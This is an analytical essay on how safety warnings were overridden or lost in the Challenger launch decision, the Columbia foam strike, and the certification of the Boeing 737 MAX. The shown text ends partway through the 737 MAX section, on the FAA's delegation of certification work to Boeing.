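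At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later explained that he had had his say and accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it at 11:45. McDonald is remembered for refusing to sign it himself. Commissioners had heard testimony that someone asked him to, but Mulloy told them he knew of no such request and that it would have been odd, since Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's flight readiness papers. Kilminster's name on the fax is consistent with both accounts. No one disputes that McDonald kept objecting after the call ended. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why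 he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range, and he added two more reasons to wait, ice on the launch pad and heavy seas where the recovery ships were. They told him that this was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

### Where the objection stopped

NASA numbered the four tiers of its launch review, with the contractors at the bottom as Level IV.

| Level | Who | What they knew of Thiokol's objection before launch |
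|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol's managers and engineers | All of it |
| III | Mulloy and Reinartz, Marshall | The objection and its reversal, but not what was said in the caucus |
| II | Aldrich, shuttle program manager, Johnson Space Center | Nothing |
| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight, NASA headquarters | Nothing |
| Outside the chain | William Lucas, director of Marshall | That some at Thiokol had raised a concern, since resolved |

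Reinartz told the commissioners that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II. He and Mulloy did phone Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to tell him that the recovery ships were running for shelter and might not reach the boosters in time to save the parachutes. Aldrich decided to go ahead. Reinartz and Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, although they had just spent more than two hours discussing them.

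Mulloy explained that the seals were a Level III matter, that Level III had resolved it, and that nobody had violated a launch rule. The weather rule he cited to the Presidential Commission set a minimum air temperature of 31°F. Under that night's forecast, a launch at 9:38 would have broken this rule too. Challenger lifted off two hours late, when the air was about 36°F. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, said that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

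Lucas heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol and Marshall had agreed, and he saw the fax. He learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported from the hearings that he did not tell Aldrich or Moore because the "reporting chain" did not require it.

A few hours later, an ice crew at the pad measured the boosters with an infrared thermometer and got about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint later failed. The crew did not report these readings, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

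The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched had they known all the facts. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched with the rings below 53°F, and Lucas said he would have objected had he known how many engineers were opposed. Both were speaking after the accident, so Hardy's statement on the call that he would not overrule Thiokol is better evidence. It suggests that the objection would have stopped the launch if Thiokol's managers had stood by it.

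Another contractor's objection did reach Aldrich, and he launched anyway. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried that ice from the launch tower would damage the heat tiles. Rockwell vice president Robert Glaysher testified that he told the 9 a.m. meeting that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered Rockwell refusing to give an "unqualified go", and a NASA engineering director said the company's statement did not sound like its usual "no-go". The Commission found the recommendation ambiguous and the decision to launch questionable. Ice played no part in the accident, but analysts later found that it had traveled far enough to strike the shuttle, although NASA had calculated that it could not.

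### Having to prove that the seal would fail

In an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. On this night, the burden of proof was reversed. Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he only noticed the change several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly how hopeless it was to try to prove that the joints would fail. Challenger's two boosters had six field joints, and five of them held. Anyone who had "proved" the night before that cold makes these joints fail would have been wrong about five of the six. Better data might not have helped much. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. A 13% chance of killing seven people is an overwhelming reason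 to wait a day, but engineers who had that figure on the night might still have had to concede that the shuttle would probably come back.

Some participants deny that the burden of proof shifted. Thiokol's Brian Russell said the call felt to him very much like a normal readiness review, and Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), who report both statements, reply that the boosters were about to fire below their 40°F certification limit. They find it hard to see how anyone could have called the boosters ready without presuming success until someone proved failure.

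Mulloy's complaint about a new rule suggests how a person could shift the burden of proof without noticing. If 24 safe flights had established the normal practice, then Thiokol was proposing a change and had to justify it. But none of those flights had launched with rings colder than 53°F, so the 53°F limit would have kept to past practice, and launching departed from it. Treating the limit as a new rule also made it harder to accept. Waiting until the afternoon would have delayed the launch by a few hours, but Mulloy thought a standing 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April.

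The burden of proof was reversed for Rockwell's managers too. John Peller, the company's vice president for engineering, recalled saying that serious damage was unlikely but that he "could not prove that it wouldn't happen". He thought he was withholding approval, because Rockwell normally had to prove that a launch was safe.

### The chart that nobody had

NASA officials testified that Thiokol's data "didn't hold together". By the standards the group had applied for years, that objection had some merit. Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Someone on the line pointed out that flight 61-A, in October 1985, had also shown blow-by, with its rings at 75°F. Thiokol's charts listed motors fired on the ground that had sealed at about 48°F, five degrees below the proposed limit of 53°F. Mulloy had two tests in which a full-size ring sealed against cold gas at 30°F, though not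 in an actual joint. Boisjoly's leading chart came unchanged from the August briefing in Washington, where it had supported a recommendation to keep flying. Even McDonald told the commissioners that he could see why NASA took issue with the 53°F limit.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes on the display of data, blamed the charts. Thiokol's engineers prepared 13, and none showed damage against temperature for all the flights. The charts gave ring temperatures for only two of the 24 flights, and for none of the flights without damage. They also concentrated on blow-by, which invited the comparison with 61-A that defeated the engineers' argument, whereas a count of all damage would have shown that 51-C was far worse. Tufte drew a scatterplot that gave 51-C a damage score of 11 and 61-A a score of 4, and claimed that "no one would have dared" to launch after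 seeing such a plot. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012), he also complained that the charts NASA's managers saw were ordered by launch date instead of temperature. A design writer at AskTog went further and wrote that Tufte's plot would have saved the astronauts.

Boisjoly and his co-authors answered that the engineers could not have drawn it. They knew the ring temperatures of only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, in a long list of data that might explain the damage, and received nothing. Even with air temperatures in hand, someone would have had to calculate how cold the rings were, which depends on how long the shuttle had stood in what weather. On 51-C the air was at 64°F and the rings at 53°F. (This also means that the plot of all seven damaged flights, which Dalal and his colleagues placed in that night's discussion,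 cannot have been among the charts Thiokol sent.)

They also argued that Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. His score adds up erosion, heating and soot, but the engineers were afraid that a cold ring would not seal at all. The two flights with blow-by were the relevant evidence for that fear, and they differed as expected. The grease was jet black on the 53°F flight, and light gray over a much shorter arc on the 75°F flight. They admit that two cases make a formally weak argument, but say that an engineer facing an unexplained and possibly fatal fault should stay within conditions that have already been flown, and that this was the argument Thiokol made.

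Robison and colleagues are more convincing than Tufte about what the engineers could have shown that evening, although Boisjoly, who co-wrote their paper, was defending his own conduct. Their charge that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures matters less, because the Commission's comparison used joint temperatures and shows the same pattern. Tufte is right that the undamaged flights held the evidence, but his criticism fits the year before the launch better than that night. Thiokol had told NASA after flight 51-C that cold made a leak more likely, and over the next twelve months neither organization worked out how warm the joints had been on the other flights.

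The plot of past damage probably would not have changed the decision. Kilminster did not deny in his fax that cold slowed the primary ring. Thiokol's managers relied on the secondary ring to stop any gas that got past the primary, and the plot would not have settled whether it could. NASA had formally stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup in 1982.

### Bad communication, bad engineering or wrongdoing

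The Commission blamed the decision-making process. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them up, and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that Marshall should have reported the objection, but identified the underlying problem as years of poor technical decisions by people who had the information, not poor communication. Every level of shuttle management had received briefings on the joint, and headquarters had received detailed ones, but nobody had proposed grounding the fleet.

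The two views concern different periods. The Commission is right about the last night, when Aldrich and Moore did not hear the warning about cold. The August 1985 briefing supports the committee, since headquarters heard most of the story and let the flights continue. But Aldrich complained that Marshall and headquarters had dealt with each other on the seals without going through his office, which supports the Commission even for 1985. He also received no anomaly reports about the erosion, because Marshall's staff had accepted the damage and no longer classified it as an anomaly.

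Diane Vaughan argues that the launch decision "resulted from NASA's institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*). In her account, everyone on the call applied the usual rules. They expected numbers, waited for the contractor's formal recommendation, and settled a Level III question at Level III. She told Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* (2021) that the managers did not argue for a launch they knew to be risky, and were as surprised as everyone else. According to the same article, social scientists before her book had explained the launch by groupthink, the tendency of close groups to suppress disagreement. Groupthink fits the silence after Kilminster read his statement, but not the hours of open argument before it.

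The House Committee on Science and Technology found that Reinartz "may have violated" NASA's readiness policy by not reporting the call to Moore, although Astronomy reports that government inquiries found no broken rules. Aldrich testified that, under the program's requirements, critical problems should go to Level II and through him to Level I. Mulloy could answer that a resolved problem was no longer critical. The rule therefore gave little protection, because the managers whose judgment was in doubt also decided whether it applied.

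McDonald and Boisjoly saw wrongdoing. McDonald told the commissioners about the call, which they had not known about, and later wrote a book, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, in which he accused people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful after the accident. Some of the record supports him. When Rogers asked whom he had told about the O-ring problem, Mulloy answered "Everyone, sir" and said the readiness papers showed it. The Commission found that the papers for this flight did not mention the problem. But amoral calculation requires knowing the danger beforehand, and lying after a disaster is better evidence that someone fears blame than that he had that knowledge.

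Managers had several motives for launching. Thiokol's managers had a contract to protect, and some critics alleged that they feared for their bid on the next one. The House committee found that the drive for 24 flights a year had put pressure on all of NASA, and said that Congress had helped to create that pressure. Rumors that the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address on the evening of the launch remain unproven, according to Aerossurance. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. But evidence from about 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the Commission's 160 interviews led Vaughan to abandon the theory that managers had knowingly gambled.

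The sociologist Charles Perrow complained that Vaughan's account emphasizes culture when it should emphasize power. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that serious failures are to be expected in complex, tightly linked technologies, and the essay *Remembering the Shuttle, Forgetting the Loom* quotes his verdict after Challenger that those who run such technologies had made a "habit of courting disaster". Much of what happened in the caucus supports his complaint. The engineers knew the joint best but had no vote, and a customer who had just called the company's reasoning appalling was waiting on the line. The one engineering executive with a vote changed it after his superior told him to put on his management hat. Mason said the only new argument was the tests on cut rings, which had not come across clearly earlier.

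This kind of power does not require anyone to have believed that the shuttle would be lost. Lund said it took him days to see that he had accepted a duty to prove failure, so it is hard to explain his decision as calculation, at least in his case. It is also hard to explain it by the group's shared beliefs alone, because those beliefs had not stopped him from recommending against the launch two hours earlier.

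## Columbia: foam strikes and the unmet requests for images

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while re-entering the atmosphere, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.9 seconds after liftoff on 16 January and hit the left wing. NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the next day. NASA then had two weeks to find out what the foam had done to Columbia, whereas Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to argue about the cold in 1986. Engineers and managers made three requests for photographs of the wing in orbit, but nobody took any.

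### A rule that no flight met

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Ice would have formed on bare metal and broken off during launch, so NASA's contractor sprayed the tank with an inch or two of foam and built up thicker pieces around the fittings by hand. The shuttle's original specification prohibited debris from any part of the tank where falling debris could endanger the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The orbiter's heat tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. The tiles and the reinforced carbon panels on the wings' leading edges had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds.

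Debris hit the orbiter on every flight. After Columbia's first mission, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the launch if they had known what the tank would shed. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

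Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand over a fitting that joined the orbiter to the tank. The Board found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

The foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches and, at the density engineers assumed, weighed some 1.7 pounds. At 750 feet per second, it carried more than 10,000 foot-pounds of energy, over a million times the design limit, though most of that energy was not directed into the wing because the foam struck at a shallow angle. But strikes on ordinary flights had exceeded the limit so often that nobody could use it to tell a dangerous strike from a routine one.

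### How a hazard became a repair job

When NASA classified an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", some office had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The first known loss of bipod foam came in June 1983. Orbiter managers closed the anomaly by reporting that they had repaired the tiles, and their paperwork did not mention correcting the foam. Three years later Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager who never heard Thiokol's objection, cited foam strikes to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk.

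In December 1988 debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the orbiter the next day with a camera on its robot arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said it "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile. Gibson thought only the thick aluminum plate that happened to lie under the gap had prevented a burn-through. NASA changed the nose-cap material and closed the matter.

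Around 1990 NASA began to describe foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repair between flights. In June 1992 a piece of bipod foam measuring 26 by 10 inches caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another declared that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". That year, for the first time, NASA launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open. By 1993 staff were closing these anomalies by calling the damage "in-family", or within past experience.

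NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that engineers understood and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that they understood the threat and that it could not harm the crew or vehicle. The foam fit neither definition, because it came off on most flights and engineers did not know why. They had drilled vent holes in it on the theory that trapped gas was forcing it off, but tests after the accident cast doubt on that theory. Officially, even an "in-family" problem had to be one that NASA had analyzed and understood, but in practice it only had to have happened before.

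NASA could still react to an unusual flight. Columbia returned from a mission launched in November 1997 with 308 marks, 109 of them more than an inch across, and NASA classified the damage as "out-of-family". The tank's engineers changed the foam over nine missions, and managers closed the anomaly when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board found that this was only the level before 1997. By then NASA was judging foam loss by comparing it with earlier foam loss, much as it had done with O-ring erosion.

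### The strike of October 2002

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on mission STS-112, a 12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp broke away and gouged the foam on part of a booster. The group that reviewed launch film recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every bipod loss it had noticed until then. At a meeting chaired by the program manager, Ron Dittemore, managers decided against it and asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by 5 December, although the next mission, STS-113, was to launch in November. They later moved the deadline until after the return of Columbia, whose mission, STS-107, had been delayed behind the other two. If a bipod ramp sheds foam on one flight in ten, the chance of at least one loss on the two flights before the new deadline is about 19%.

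Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for launching STS-113 at its readiness review on 31 October. His slides listed several reasons why the tank was safe to fly:

- The ramp's design and manufacture had not changed (which was wrong).
- The workers who applied the foam each had more than 20 years' experience.
- The chance of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights".
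- No loss of foam had endangered an orbiter in 112 flights, including three known flights that lost bipod foam.

Experienced workers had also built the ramp that failed three weeks earlier. The Board pointed out that an unchanged chance of losing foam was not reassuring, because the chance was already high. The record of 112 flights provides little evidence about the danger of large pieces, since by Smelser's count only three flights had shed them from the ramp. Even if such a piece destroyed the shuttle 63% of the time, all three flights would survive about one time in twenty (0.37 cubed).

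NASA's safety office also reported a 99% probability that the same area would not shed foam. Its analysts started counting after the last loss they knew of, which removed the earlier losses from the sample. They also included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, and assumed that flights without pictures had lost none.

Bryan O'Connor, the head of that office, did raise a challenge at the review. A Johnson Space Center manager later recalled that the tank project had been "severely wire brushed" for saying that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. The participants then agreed to call foam an "accepted risk", and STS-113 flew in November with the same kind of ramp. Nobody discussed the unsolved foam loss at Columbia's review, because the rules required discussion of anomalies and it had been classified only as an "action".

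Managers had reasons not to want an anomaly. STS-113 had to bring home a space station crew before the crew exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit. NASA had also promised the White House and Congress that it would launch the Node 2 station module on 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials denied undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board sided with the workforce. It concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions such as this one.

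### A damage model 400 times outside its tests

The film reviewers who found the strike on Columbia on 17 January had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an orbiter so late in the ascent. None of their cameras showed the point of impact clearly, and one was out of focus because NASA had not maintained its lens. That afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, managers at NASA and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, recorded that there was "no rush". They believed the carbon panels were too tough for foam to break.

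The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, analyzed the strike. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team", with defined authority and a manager to report to, when a strike fell outside past experience. The engineers never received that status, and program managers gave them little direction beyond a deadline of 24 January.

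Over the holiday weekend, Boeing's analysts estimated the foam's size, speed and angle, and the Board later found their estimates remarkably accurate. To predict the damage, they used a formula called Crater:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*₁^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *ρ*₂^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, *L* and *d* are the projectile's length and diameter, and *ρ*₁ is its density. *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with projectiles of up to three cubic inches, because nobody believed anything larger could hit the orbiter. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times that size, and the team thought it might be 640 times. At equal speed and density, the formula predicts that a cylinder 20 inches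 long and six inches wide will dig about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder, but no test had checked whether depth really increases this way with size.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminum beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had overestimated damage in small tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The tiles did have that layer, but the engineers were assuming that a formula that overestimated damage from three cubic inches of debris would also overestimate it for a piece of foam of over a thousand. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it for this strike. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced staff in California, who had handed the work over that month.

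For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula based on ice. It predicted that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would hold. Some were uneasy, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

### Three requests for a photograph

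The engineers knew their estimates were weak, and military telescopes or satellites might have photographed the wing. Requests for such images went up by three routes.

| Who asked | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the film reviewers, 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale called a Defense Department representative on 22 January, and NASA cancelled that morning |
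| Bob White of United Space Alliance, for his staff on the Debris Assessment Team, 21 January | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration at Johnson | Austin asked a military support office what a request would involve, and the inquiry ended with Hale's |
| Rodney Rocha, for the whole team, 21 January | Paul Shack, who managed shuttle engineering at Johnson | Shack wrote the next day that the orbiter's managers were not asking for outside help |

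Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group that ran the flight. On 22 January, after Austin told her about the inquiries, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of them did, and at 8:30 a.m. NASA's liaison officer told the military that the agency no longer needed help. NASA had made and withdrawn the request within 90 minutes. Ham has said that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted images. The Board noted that she never asked the team's members, although they were analyzing the strike.

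Notes from that day record Ham's reason as "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried that turning Columbia toward the cameras would interrupt its experiments. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

Some of the engineers learned of the refusal before they met that afternoon, but did not realize that Ham had been responding largely to Hale's inquiry and not to theirs. A United Space Alliance manager had told Madera that NASA would seek images only if the need was "mandatory", a term that most team members could not define when investigators asked. The engineers wanted the images because they could not tell whether the damage was dangerous, but to get them they had to show that it was. Thiokol's engineers had also had to prove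 danger, but they could not have produced the missing data overnight, whereas in 2003 the military had already begun looking for a suitable camera.

Rocha had asked Shack on 21 January whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help, and warned that without pictures the answers could range from acceptable to "horrible". After the refusal, he wrote an e-mail calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and asking his managers whether they remembered NASA's safety posters, which read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the message and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

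The next day Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined, thinking that the program's managers would still refuse. Conte took his concern to a flight director anyway, who asked a colleague and then wrote that it was "a dead issue". A last chance came on 29 January, when William Readdy, head of space flight at NASA headquarters, accepted an offer of military help. But since the analysis had found no danger, he said that taking the pictures must not interfere with other work, and the military took none.

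### The briefing on 24 January

Before presenting their results, members of the Debris Assessment Team considered adding a slide to argue for images but dropped the idea. So many engineers came to the briefing at 7 a.m. on 24 January that they lined the hallway. The presenters described five damage scenarios, mostly involving tiles. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater had never been tested on anything near this size. They also said their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and engineers in the audience thought managers heard only that. The Board judged that the slides were so badly constructed that they played down the main assumptions and uncertainties.

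An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarized the briefing for Ham's team without the slides. He said he was "kind of just jumping to the conclusion". He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it hit, and raised the chance of losing a whole tile. Ham asked whether that would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack said it would. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the strike, so a manager who relied on them would not have known it had been discussed.

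By then a flight director had e-mailed the crew that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

Engineers kept working after the meeting. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley center, suspected that heat might burst Columbia's tires and arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group of engineers but shared the worst results only with his own managers and a few colleagues. On 28 January he asked one of them whether people were now "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best".

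### What the managers knew at the time

The Board counted eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, but anyone who knows how a flight ended can find such moments in its record. On 21 January Ham's team discussed excess landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before it came to the foam. In a 1990 study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. They attributed some 40% of that risk to debris, or about 1 in 2,500 per flight. A manager who relied on such figures could reasonably have considered the foam a minor concern.

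The e-mails sent during the flight answer much of this objection, because people wrote them before they knew the outcome. On 21 January Ham read the slides used to clear STS-113 and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The next day she asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light ever to endanger an orbiter. Austin replied "NO", said that reviews had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris, and named the carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert whose reassurances managers relied on, wrote that at 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the orbiter's underside, damage from a large enough piece could let heat burn a hole and destroy the vehicle, though he expected only a shallow gouge this time.

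The managers knew that foam could kill a crew, and that the outcome depended on its size, speed and point of impact. The engineers wanted images to find out what this strike had done. The decision not to get them can be criticized without hindsight.

The documents do not show that anyone should have known the wing was broken. Most of the engineers' worries concerned tiles, the landing-gear door and the tires, and the Langley group did not consider that Columbia might break up. On 26 January Rocha himself accepted the last analysis and reported no danger to the flight. The next day a manager asked him and several colleagues whether they agreed. They all did, although most of the engineers still wanted the images.

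Ham's e-mail also complicates the idea that people at NASA believed what they signed. She had attended the review that accepted Smelser's argument, and three months later she called the argument lousy, but she still treated its conclusion as sound for the flight in orbit. She told Dittemore that she had asked Smelser to address the foam at a review for the next mission, whose preparations she would be managing. The record suggests that a decision to accept a fault can remain in force after managers have stopped believing the reasons for it. It does not suggest that Ham knew Columbia was in danger and accepted the risk, as amoral calculation would require.

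### Whether a rescue was possible

The Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had discovered the damage. In NASA's scenario, managers request images on the third day of the flight, the images are inconclusive, and a spacewalk on the fifth day reveals a hole. A spacewalk was necessary because the crew could not see the damaged part of the wing from inside and Columbia carried no robot arm. By resting and saving supplies, the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air would have run out.

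Atlantis was already being prepared for launch on 1 March. Crews working around the clock could have readied it by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, leaving a five-day window. Four astronauts would have flown it up beside Columbia and brought its seven astronauts across by spacewalk. Everything would have had to go right, and Atlantis would have launched with the same kind of foam ramp. NASA also considered having Columbia's astronauts pack the hole with metal scavenged from the cabin and hold it in place with a bag of water that would freeze. NASA called the repair "high risk" because it could not verify that the patch would survive re-entry.

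The Board called a rescue "challenging but feasible", provided that managers had established the damage beyond doubt before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. Managers cancelled the inquiries that day. White and Rocha had asked for images only the day before, so even prompt approval would probably have come too late for this plan. Page had asked on the second day, but Hale did not call the military until the seventh. A photograph might also have been inconclusive, as NASA's scenario assumed, and someone would then have had to order a spacewalk.

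### What had changed since 1986

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, moved management of the shuttle program to headquarters and stopped calling the shuttle "operational" in the way an airliner is. It also created a headquarters safety office, but without the "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency that the Rogers Commission had asked for. Each space center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a silent safety program, schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected results had all returned before Columbia was lost. Over the previous decade, the program had lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA had contracted out some of its safety oversight.

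During Columbia's flight, O'Connor heard about a possible request for images and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. A contractor on the safety staff asked a colleague on the Debris Assessment Team about the analysis, was told it was adequate, and asked nothing more. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organizational cause of the accident was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", according to Warwick's report on the findings.

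Thiokol also had more power over Challenger's launch than the Debris Assessment Team had over Columbia's return. In 1986 NASA wanted Thiokol's signature before it would launch, so NASA managers had to persuade the company to change its recommendation. In 2003 NASA didn't need the team's consent to bring Columbia home, so managers could leave its request for images unanswered while the flight continued toward landing.

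The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) treats the Challenger and Columbia accidents as a single pattern, in which NASA came to accept foam loss as it had accepted O-ring damage, through what the chapter's heading calls "the normalization of deviance". The chapter is not independent support for Diane Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). NASA's own anomaly files do not depend on her interpretation, and they fit her sequence closely up to 1997. Her theory explains less of the decision after STS-112, when managers departed from NASA's practice of classifying known bipod foam losses as anomalies, and so avoided having to resolve this one before the next launch.

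## Boeing 737 MAX: safety findings that did not reach the regulator

NASA decided for itself whether its shuttles were safe to fly, but Boeing needs a certificate from an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), before airlines can carry passengers in a new model. This ought to make it harder for the company to justify accepting a fault. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

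*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of what people at Boeing knew beforehand. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, often in a prosecutorial tone, but it quotes Boeing's emails and test records and includes some of the company's replies.

### A software fix and a promise about training

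In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing concluded that it had no time to design a new airplane, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 is a 1960s design that sits low. The engines on the previous version hung only 17 inches above the ground, so engineers mounted the new ones higher and further forward. In that position, the engines' thrust could tip the nose up further when the airplane was already flying nose-high. This risked a stall, a loss of lift that makes an airplane drop. In one test maneuver, pilots also felt the control column slacken where FAA rules require a smooth response.

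Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (roughly, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, this happened more than 20 times. Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The day before the crash, MCAS had misfired on the same airplane, and an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit had told the crew to use the switches. The captain logged the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn that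 the switches had worked.

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cost it at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on one customer. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because it might have led the FAA to require the training.

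Boeing staff warned in the minutes of a June 2013 meeting that if the company emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. When the committee asked about this in 2020, Boeing's lawyer replied that the staff had agreed to keep the name. The committee pointed out that he had omitted the decision to describe MCAS differently to outsiders.

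### Company employees who decided for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate part of its certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a program that took full effect in 2009, large manufacturers pick these people themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, called authorized representatives. They judged on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules, while Boeing paid and supervised them. A panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes counted 24 FAA engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing, about one for every 60 representatives.

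In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents with its own staff, then delegated that to Boeing too.

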